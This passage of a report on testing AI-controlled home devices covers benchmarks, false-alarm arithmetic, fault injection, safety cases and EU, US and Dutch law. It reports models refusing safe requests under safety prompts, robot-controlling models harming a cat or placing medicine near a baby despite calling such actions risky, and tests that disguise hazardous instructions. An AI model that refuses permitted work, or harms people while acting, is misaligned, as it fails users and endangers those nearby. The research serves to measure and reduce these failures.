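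A simple instruction to be careful can make a model refuse safe requests. *MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) measures this with SafeAware-VH, a test that pairs 400 dangerous instructions with 400 similar-sounding safe ones, such as putting a metal or a ceramic bowl in the microwave. Without safety instructions, GPT-4o rejected 70.1 percent of the dangerous requests and none of the safe ones. With a safety prompt, it rejected 92.9 percent of the dangerous requests but also 23.8 percent of the safe ones. Llama 3 8B, a small model, rejected 45.6 percent of the safe requests when given the prompt.

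To address this, the team had several models debate each request while another model scored their arguments. With GPT-4o, this raised the share of dangerous requests rejected to 96.8 percent and cut the share of safe requests rejected to 15.3 percent. A debate takes about 10 to 15 seconds, which is acceptable before turning on an oven but too slow to help when someone is about to fall.

Models make the same kinds of error with pictures. Lu and colleagues tested HomeGuard, their small hazard detector, on 512 unsafe and 272 safe pictures made by editing photographs of real rooms. They also checked whether each model gave the right reason for its alarm.

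| Model | Missed-danger rate | False-alarm rate | Unsafe pictures with the right hazard named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.0% | 55.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.6% | 25.2% | 61.0% |
| HomeGuard, 8 billion parameters | 9.0% | 13.1% | 74.9% |

GPT-4o mini flagged 88 percent of the dangerous pictures but correctly identified the hazard in well under half of them. An alarm with the wrong explanation may be little help, because the user may look for the stated hazard, find nothing and carry on.

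HomeGuard had a low false-alarm rate on some tests, but its rate on an outside set of pictures was 25 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. EmbodiSafety separately counts over-reactions, meaning responses that do too much. HomeGuard over-reacted in 62.9 percent of EmbodiSafety's single-picture cases. Among stronger models from late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 over-reacted in 49.2 percent of those cases and GPT-6 Astra in 41.7 percent, though their responses almost never caused harm. These figures come from difficult test cases, and the models would probably make fewer errors in ordinary home use.

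### Checking once a minute

Even a much lower false-alarm rate is a problem in a device that is always on. A device that checks the room every minute makes 1,440 checks a day, so if it wrongly flags 1 percent of safe moments, it raises about 14 false alarms.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how rare danger is. If *π* is the share of checks at which a danger is present, *f* the false-alarm rate and *m* the missed-danger rate, then

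share of alarms that are real = *π*(1 − *m*) / [*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*f*].

Suppose a real danger is present at one check every 30 days, and the device misses 5 percent of dangers. With *π* = 1/43,200, *m* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.01, only 0.22 percent of alarms would be real, or about one in 450. Most households would have switched the device off long before a real alarm occurred. The false-alarm rate *f* would have to fall to about 0.01 percent to average one false alarm a week.

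Requiring two alarms in a row would achieve that if the errors were independent, since 1 percent of 1 percent is 0.01 percent. They usually aren't, because a coat on a chair that looks like a child will still look like a child a minute later. Waiting for a second alarm also takes a minute, and the overheating pan in the HomeLoop simulation caught fire in less than three minutes.

Checking less often, but when danger is more likely, works better. For example, a cheap sensor can wake the model only when the hob is on and something in the kitchen has moved. If the model wakes 20 times a day, a 1 percent false-alarm rate gives an average of one false alarm every five days. The model will miss a danger if the sensor doesn't wake it, so the sensor's threshold should be low.

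### From single actions to whole tasks

A model that can identify an action as dangerous may still take it while working on something else. Farag and colleagues tested this with 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato or making breakfast. Each scene had 96 objects and 12 possible hazards on average, and every task could be done safely. The model wrote a complete plan, and a program carried it out in a text-based simulation and checked for hazards during and after the task.

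Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2 percent of dangerous single actions. If it avoided each of 12 independent hazards that reliably, about 91 percent of its plans would be free of hazards (0.992¹² ≈ 0.91). Without safety guidance, 37 percent were. The length of the tasks therefore explains only a small part of the drop from 99.2 to 37 percent.

Models planned more safely when given guidance. With examples of safe plans, written guidelines and a chance to revise its own plan, Gemini produced hazard-free plans for 85 percent of tasks. It completed 78 percent of tasks both successfully and safely, while no other model exceeded 64 percent. However, the guidelines summarised the hazards in the test, and a real home would contain others. Some models also completed fewer tasks when they had to revise their plans. GPT-5 mini's success rate, for example, fell from 80 to 61 percent.

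Most of Gemini's remaining failures were hazards it left behind in the home, such as a stove still on. This supports having a fixed program make the final check that every burner is off. The hazards also include dirty plates and open cupboards, so the percentages are not injury rates.

### What a model does when it controls the robot

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models control a simulated robot arm on a kitchen table. In one scene, the model is told to close the microwave, but a cat is in the way of the door. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the risk, it answered that closing the door was dangerous. While controlling the arm, the model planned to keep clear of the cat but hit the cat with the door.

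The LBJ-Bench test contains 91 hazardous scenes and 12 safe ones. Each hazardous scene has three disguised versions of the instruction. One replaces the names of dangerous objects with vague descriptions, another adds an everyday reason for the request, and the last does both. The test runs in a closed loop, so the model receives new camera pictures after it acts and then chooses its next actions. It can also refuse. A program uses the positions of the objects in the simulator to determine whether harm occurred. People who watched 100 of the recordings agreed with the program on 98.

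Chang and colleagues report results by type of hazard. The "bodily contact and fire" column below combines their fire, heat, collision and electrical scenes and leaves out poisoning and property damage.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Caused harm when acting | Harm, bodily contact and fire only | Completed safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 23.8% | 7.1% | 91.7% |
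| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 26.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 31.1% | 13.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 39.2% | 11.9% | 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 63.4% | 48.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 8.3% |

Qwen3-VL-235B looks safe only because it could do very little, and it failed at nearly all the safe tasks too. The same applies to robot models that turn pictures directly into movements. After one of them, π0.5, was trained further on harmless tasks, its completion rate on safe tasks rose from 19 to 39 percent, and its harm rate rose from 19 to 35 percent. A low harm rate is therefore little evidence that a model is safe unless the model can also complete safe tasks.

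For the leading models, most of the harm came from poisoning scenes, where the robot put medicine or a cleaning product near food or within a child's reach. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 95 percent of these scenes but never in the heat scenes. A closed bottle beside a baby is less immediately dangerous than a hot pan, so the overall rate overstates how dangerous the leading models would be around heat or blades. Still, poisoning is one of the leading causes of preventable death at home, and an assistant that tidies rooms should be able to store medicine safely.

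Disguising the instruction made little difference. Averaged over 12 models, the harm rate was 37.5 percent with the plain instruction and between 34.9 and 40.5 percent with the disguised ones. Whether the instruction revealed the danger mattered more. Models caused harm in half of the cases where only the picture showed the danger, compared with a quarter of those where the words made it clear. A filter that reads only the user's request would miss the cases where models caused harm more often.

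In 49 percent of the harmful runs, the model's written thoughts neither mentioned the victim nor treated the source of danger as a hazard. Claude Fable 5.2 more often noticed a danger but guarded against the wrong one. In one run, it avoided touching a baby but put medicine beside the baby. Having models write their reasoning before acting barely changed the harm rate, but reminding them that the people and animals were living beings lowered the rate from 37 to 30 percent.

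The gap between answering and acting may be smaller than the table suggests. The researchers asked about risk only in hazardous scenes, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting, and the question itself draws attention to danger. A designer can use this effect by adding a separate check that prompts a model with "Could this hurt someone?" before each physical action, provided the false-alarm rate is low enough.

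### How well the tests match real devices

Generated videos let researchers test whether models recognise a child's fall without anyone getting hurt, but the models used to make the videos may affect the results. Google's Veo 3 produced the ASIMOV videos from scenarios written with a Gemini model, and Gemini had the smallest performance gap between text and video. Gemini may be better at video, or it may benefit from a video style close to its own training data. Footage filmed in real homes with actors and dummies could help show which explanation is right.

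Simulated homes also leave out much of the physics. LBJ-Bench has no real heat or breakage, so "harm" means a dangerous arrangement of objects, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. Models also sometimes treat the scene as artificial. They often called the baby a doll and carried on until the researchers added the sentence "This is a real home and everything in the images is real". In a real home, a model could mistake a child lying still for a doll.

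Evidence from physical robots is limited. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an evaluation of a leading model, which researchers stopped after unsafe actions damaged the robot. It also describes a study of attacks in which GPT-6 Astra produced the harmful outcome in all five tasks on a physical arm, with one trial each. Five trials are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the problem also occurs outside simulation.

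Published tests can also end up in training data. ASIMOV-2.0 has been public since September 2025, so a model released in 2026 may have learned some of its answers. The hospital database receives new cases every year, so testers could build new scenarios from the latest records and keep them private until after the evaluation.

The largest gap is that none of these tests has a model choose the current for a muscle stimulator, the temperature of a glove or the position of a virtual panel in front of a road. Even *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which scores robot movements with temporal logic, does not yet cover how close the robot comes to people or damage from heat.

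Testers could adapt the ASIMOV images to these devices by changing the stated limits to ones such as "The wearer has no feeling in the left hand" or "The wearer is standing on a ladder". The model would then have to choose which stimulation, if any, is safe. Each case would need a harmless version, such as the same wearer sitting in a chair, so that a model could not score well by always refusing.

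## Testing the whole device, and what the law requires

A glove whose model recognises a hot pan can still burn its wearer if a switch sticks, so engineers also test the finished device. They start on a workbench, where nobody can get hurt, and let people near the device only after cheaper tests have exposed most of its faults.

### Measuring the device at its worst

In a bench test, a script replaces the AI model and sends the most extreme commands the device will accept. If the device stays within its limits, its safety doesn't depend on the model sending safe commands.

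To measure force, the tester lets the device strike and squeeze a sensor on a spring about as stiff as the body part it represents, with pressure-sensitive film on top to find sharp edges. For heat, the tester runs the device until its surface stops getting warmer, then repeats the test under a blanket and with the heater's switch jammed on. For AR glasses, a camera sits where the wearer's eye would be and records how quickly a panel disappears. The tester also has to allow for instrument error. If a force gauge can be off by 5 percent, its reading must be below about 133 N to show that a device meets the 140 N limit for sustained pressing on the hand.

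The international standard for muscle stimulators, IEC 60601-2-10, limits low-frequency current to 50 mA, measured through a 500-ohm resistor that stands in for the body. The limit applies to the root mean square, a kind of average that includes the gaps between pulses. If each pulse is 30 mA, lasts 0.3 milliseconds and repeats 40 times a second, current flows for 1.2 percent of the time and the root mean square is 30 × √0.012, or about 3.3 mA. The stimulator is well within the limit, but the same pulses could pull a hand onto a hot pan, because a bench test measures what the device can deliver and not whether the model triggers it at a safe moment.

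### Causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, testers deliberately make something fail and measure how long the device takes to reach its safe state.

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost tracking | Cover the sensors, or shift the reported position by a metre | A robot stops or moves away; glasses remove objects fixed to the surroundings | The device treats the last known position as current |
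| Frozen camera | Keep sending one old picture at the normal rate | The device treats the view as unknown | A watchdog that only counts pictures detects nothing wrong |
| Dropped network | Disconnect during an action and reconnect minutes later | The appliance reaches its safe state by itself | An old "on" command runs after the connection returns |
| Delayed model | Hold back the model's answer for ten seconds | The device discards the answer | The device acts on a scene that has since changed |

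When a fault happens matters as much as its type, so testers should make an exoskeleton's sensor fail mid-step as well as while the wearer is standing still. Two faults can also happen at once, and ten possible faults make 45 pairs.

Mortezapoor and colleagues built a program that can inject faults into their wheeled VR robot, including wheel slip, delays, failed components and operating system crashes. Their published fault tests cover only errors in the tracked positions. Some logs from those tests recorded collisions that had not happened, because the test program calculated distances from the falsified positions. The team found the mistake by looking at images of the simulated scene. The same flaw could hide a real collision, so testers need to measure the outcome with data that the fault doesn't affect.

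### Simulated users

A simulated user can walk into a robot thousands of times without harm. Mortezapoor and colleagues store each test in a file with the user's path, the faults and the conditions for passing, so they can repeat the test exactly after changing the software. The paths can be straight lines, arcs, zigzags or recordings of real people walking.

To decide what to test, four experts and a coordinating researcher listed over 100 hazardous situations and rated the likelihood and severity of each. They expected position errors and wheel slip to be the most frequent, occurring seven to ten times an hour. They rated a user's hands touching the robot unexpectedly as "inconceivable", which seems optimistic when the user can't see the robot. Such ratings help to set the order of the tests, but they are guesses until the tests confirm them.

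Testers can use a simulated user to find dangerous combinations of movements, but only among the behaviours that someone has programmed. A person who took one second longer to stop than the simulated user in the published tests would walk another 1.2 metres, but the robot may be only 0.8 metres away when the warning appears. Testers should therefore vary the reaction time and include simulated users who step backwards, ignore the warning or fall over.

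### Trials with people

Tests with volunteers show how people misread warnings or misuse controls in ways no programmer expected. Volunteers shouldn't face the real danger, so testers can use a foam knife, a cold pan or a projected car to see whether someone would have been hurt.

Before a trial, an independent ethics committee reviews the plan. The researchers explain the risks, obtain each volunteer's consent, and exclude people for whom the device is especially dangerous, such as pacemaker users in a trial of muscle stimulation. Volunteers can leave at any time. The researchers should start the device at low strength and decide beforehand which events will end the trial. In the United States, the FDA must also approve a study of a medical device that poses a serious risk.

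Someone outside the test area should watch with a stop button, but this safeguard can also fail. Mortezapoor and colleagues note that the overseer may misjudge the scene, miss a change on a monitor or fall ill, and that the button's battery may run down. Their robot stops if it loses contact with the button, but only after a delay. The team also considered simpler protections, such as reinforced shoes in case the robot drives over a foot, and enough distance from the arm that users can get out of its reach by pulling their hands back.

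Healthy adults usually test the device first. If the product is for people with weak muscles or numb skin, a later trial has to include them, at lower limits and with a clinician present.

### How many trials are enough

As with the oven command, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and about 47,000 trials are needed.

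Mortezapoor and colleagues' best configuration had no collisions in 100 requests, so the upper bound on its collision rate is 3 percent per request. The test took 97 minutes, so the result can't rule out almost two collisions an hour. At the same pace, reaching 30,000 requests would take about 20 days of continuous simulation.

Repeated trials with the same person are not independent, since someone who understands a warning once will probably understand it again. With *N* trials in total and *m* per person, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

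*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *ρ* measures how alike one person's trials are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 30 people each do 100 trials and *ρ* is 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 275. A clean result then gives an upper bound of about 1.1 percent, not 0.1 percent. Trials with people are therefore good for finding common misunderstandings and poor for finding rare injuries.

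Testing alone is impractical for very rare failures. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, has a reliability level that requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years with one device. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of relays and sensors and from how the parts back each other up. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a neural network will make errors in a kitchen, which is another reason to use simpler parts for the final safeguard.

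### After the sale and after an update

Rare failures mostly appear once many people own the device. Ten thousand pairs of glasses worn for an hour a day accumulate 3 million hours of use in 300 days. But injuries can go unreported, because someone who trips over a kerb may not think to blame a notification. Manufacturers should also count near misses, such as when a user presses the stop button or the safety filter blocks a command. They need to record the hours of use as well, so that they can calculate how often near misses happen.

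After a model update, much of the earlier evidence no longer applies. The bench results for the motor, heater and cut-out still hold if those parts have not changed. The 30,000 clean trials do not carry over, because they tested a different model's decisions. A manufacturer that changed its model every month would need 30,000 new trials a month.

Replaying recorded requests makes this practical. If the new model chooses the same action as the old one in 29,900 of 30,000 recorded cases, people need to review only the other 100, provided they had checked the old actions properly. The recordings must be varied enough to represent real use, and some should be new each time, or developers will gradually fit the model to the test. If the new model warns a wearer two seconds later than the old one, a recording can't show what the wearer would do in those two seconds; only a simulation or a trial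 can. Releasing the update to 1 percent of devices first limits the harm from whatever the tests missed.

### Arguing that the device is safe

A safety case is a written argument that connects the evidence to a claim about safety in a stated setting. To write one, the manufacturer has to explain why its test results support the claim. For example, the claim might be that a pair of AR glasses does not make its wearer more likely to step in front of a vehicle. The evidence below is invented.

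| Step in the argument | Evidence | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Panels disappear before the wearer reaches a kerb | No failures in 30,000 varied recordings of people approaching kerbs | Few recordings from rain or darkness |
| The display clears if the camera or detector fails | Cleared within 0.2 seconds in every fault test | Testers caused only one fault at a time |
| Wearers notice traffic as well as people without glasses do | 40 volunteers on a closed route with foam cars | Volunteers knew they were in a test |
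| The claim remains true after updates | Replayed recordings and a staged release | Recordings can't show how wearers react |

The gap in the top row limits the claim to dry daylight. Until the manufacturer has better recordings, the glasses should show nothing when the wearer is near a road in rain or at night.

Nancy Leveson, one of the developers of STPA, has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a product is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop looking once the argument seems complete. In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years.

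Supporters of safety cases, including Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, respond that a safety case should include an active search for reasons it might be wrong. The column of gaps in the table is a simple version of this search. But people who want to sell the glasses could fill that column with weak objections and dismiss them. A separate team, rewarded for finding ways the glasses could hurt the wearer, would be a better check.

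### What the product standards leave out

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UL 8400 (2023) | VR, AR and mixed-reality headsets, including shock, fire and effects of the display such as flicker | Whether an AI model puts a panel in front of a car |
| ISO 13482 (2014; its revision widens the scope to service robots) | Non-medical robots that fetch things, carry people or assist movement | A user who can't see the robot |
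| IEC 60601-1 (2005, amended 2012 and 2020) and 60601-2-10 (2012, amended 2016 and 2023) | Electrical safety of medical devices, and the output of nerve and muscle stimulators | Whether the movement that the current causes is safe |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Methods for using AI in functions that people's safety depends on | Numerical limits for a particular device |

Mortezapoor and colleagues reviewed the robot standards and found that none fitted a VR robot that has to approach its user quickly. They describe ISO 13482 as focused on healthcare, although it excludes medical devices. They are right, though, that it wasn't written for someone wearing a VR headset.

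The joint ISO and IEC work on TS 22440 builds on a 2024 technical report, TR 5469, which separates AI that makes decisions inside a safety function from AI that is isolated so it can't affect one. A vision model that decides when a robot must stop is in the first group, while a language model that requests an oven temperature can be in the second if a separate cut-out limits the heat.

None of these standards sets a pass mark for first-aid advice, for an AI model's choice of which muscle to contract, or for how much a notification distracts someone from the road. Certification also covers one product at a time, so a heater and a window motor can each pass and still be hazardous together once an assistant controls both.

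### European Union law

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation applies to consumer products wherever more specific EU law doesn't cover the risk. Manufacturers may sell only safe products, and when assessing safety they must consider children, older people, connections to other products and any ability of the product to learn or predict. They must also report serious accidents to the authorities without undue delay. The regulation is broad enough to cover many AI devices, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate for them.

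Other laws are more specific, and several dates fall within the next two years.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2024 | General Product Safety Regulation |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions in the AI Act, and marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules for products sold after this date, which treat software as a product |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
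| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as employment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law |

The AI Act dates come from an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* lists the amended dates. The last date matters most for bodily injury. AI is high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component, and the relevant product law requires an outside body to assess that product. A medical muscle stimulator run by AI could meet that test. Ordinary AI glasses that answer questions probably don't, even though a false report about an ambulance could lead to a death.

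The Machinery Regulation covers many robots and powered doors but excludes most household appliances, which have their own rules. It requires an outside assessment when a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether that phrase includes a neural network that stops learning before sale. A manufacturer can avoid the question by using a fixed program for the safety function. The regulation also requires records of safety software versions installed after sale to be kept for five years. Anyone who makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard can become subject to the manufacturer's legal duties.

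How the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together has been disputed. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* describes a provisional deal in May 2026 that spared AI in machinery from having to satisfy both. The National Law Review's account of the final text still lists machinery among the products with later AI Act dates. Either way, the Machinery Regulation's requirements start in January 2027.

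### United States law

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) doesn't approve ovens, headsets or robot vacuums before sale. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours. The CPSC can order a recall after a hearing, though companies usually agree to a recall without being ordered to. This system works reasonably well for a heater that catches fire. It is less clear when something an assistant says counts as a product defect, particularly if the assistant gives a different answer the next time.

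Medical devices come under the FDA instead. A company that wants to sell a powered muscle stimulator normally has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A stimulator whose AI model generates movements for unfamiliar tasks may have no close equivalent, and would then need a fuller review.

The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes and the tests each must pass. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Such a plan suits a small adjustment to how a network sets stimulation strength. Replacing one general-purpose model with another would be much harder to describe in advance, because the new model could change every decision.

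### Who can remove unsafe glasses

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found the danger in the tests of AI glasses but has limited power to act on it. It can fine companies for unlawful use of personal data, but it can't ban the glasses by itself, according to a Reuters report carried by Internetua. That power belongs to product-safety bodies, which in the Netherlands include the NVWA for consumer products and the RDI for radio equipment such as wireless glasses. The data protection authority expects wider powers under the AI Act.

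Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, criticised the authority for giving buying advice when its job is to enforce privacy law. The group argued that people can get product reviews from a consumer organisation, and that a regulator that calls the risks very large should get the glasses off the market. It has a point about enforcement, because European privacy law lets a data protection authority order a company to stop processing data, which could disable the camera features without a sales ban. But if a company has its European headquarters in another country, that country's authority normally takes the lead. Privacy enforcement also wouldn't solve the medical problem, because glasses that never recorded anyone unlawfully could still refer to an ambulance that doesn't exist.

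The authority has not answered the group directly. It does not rule out a ban, according to Nieuws.nl's *Camerabril kan gevaarlijk zijn, waarschuwt privacywaakhond AP* (2026), but any ban would have to be legally sound, workable and proportionate, and take account of blind and partially sighted people. Its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, told Leudal.nieuws.nl that simply banning everything gives some room at first but can't continue indefinitely. The authority wants manufacturers to make AI reliable enough to give advice that affects health or safety.

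Those objections to banning all camera glasses are reasonable, but they are weaker against withdrawing a particular model, which is how product-safety law usually works. Shops can stop selling a model without waiting for the authorities, as the optician chain Hans Anders did when it paused sales of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses in October. To order a withdrawal, the authorities need the brand names and test records, which the data protection authority has not published. With those, the NVWA or the RDI could repeat the resuscitation test and act against the glasses that failed it, while leaving on sale the ones that a blind person can use safely.
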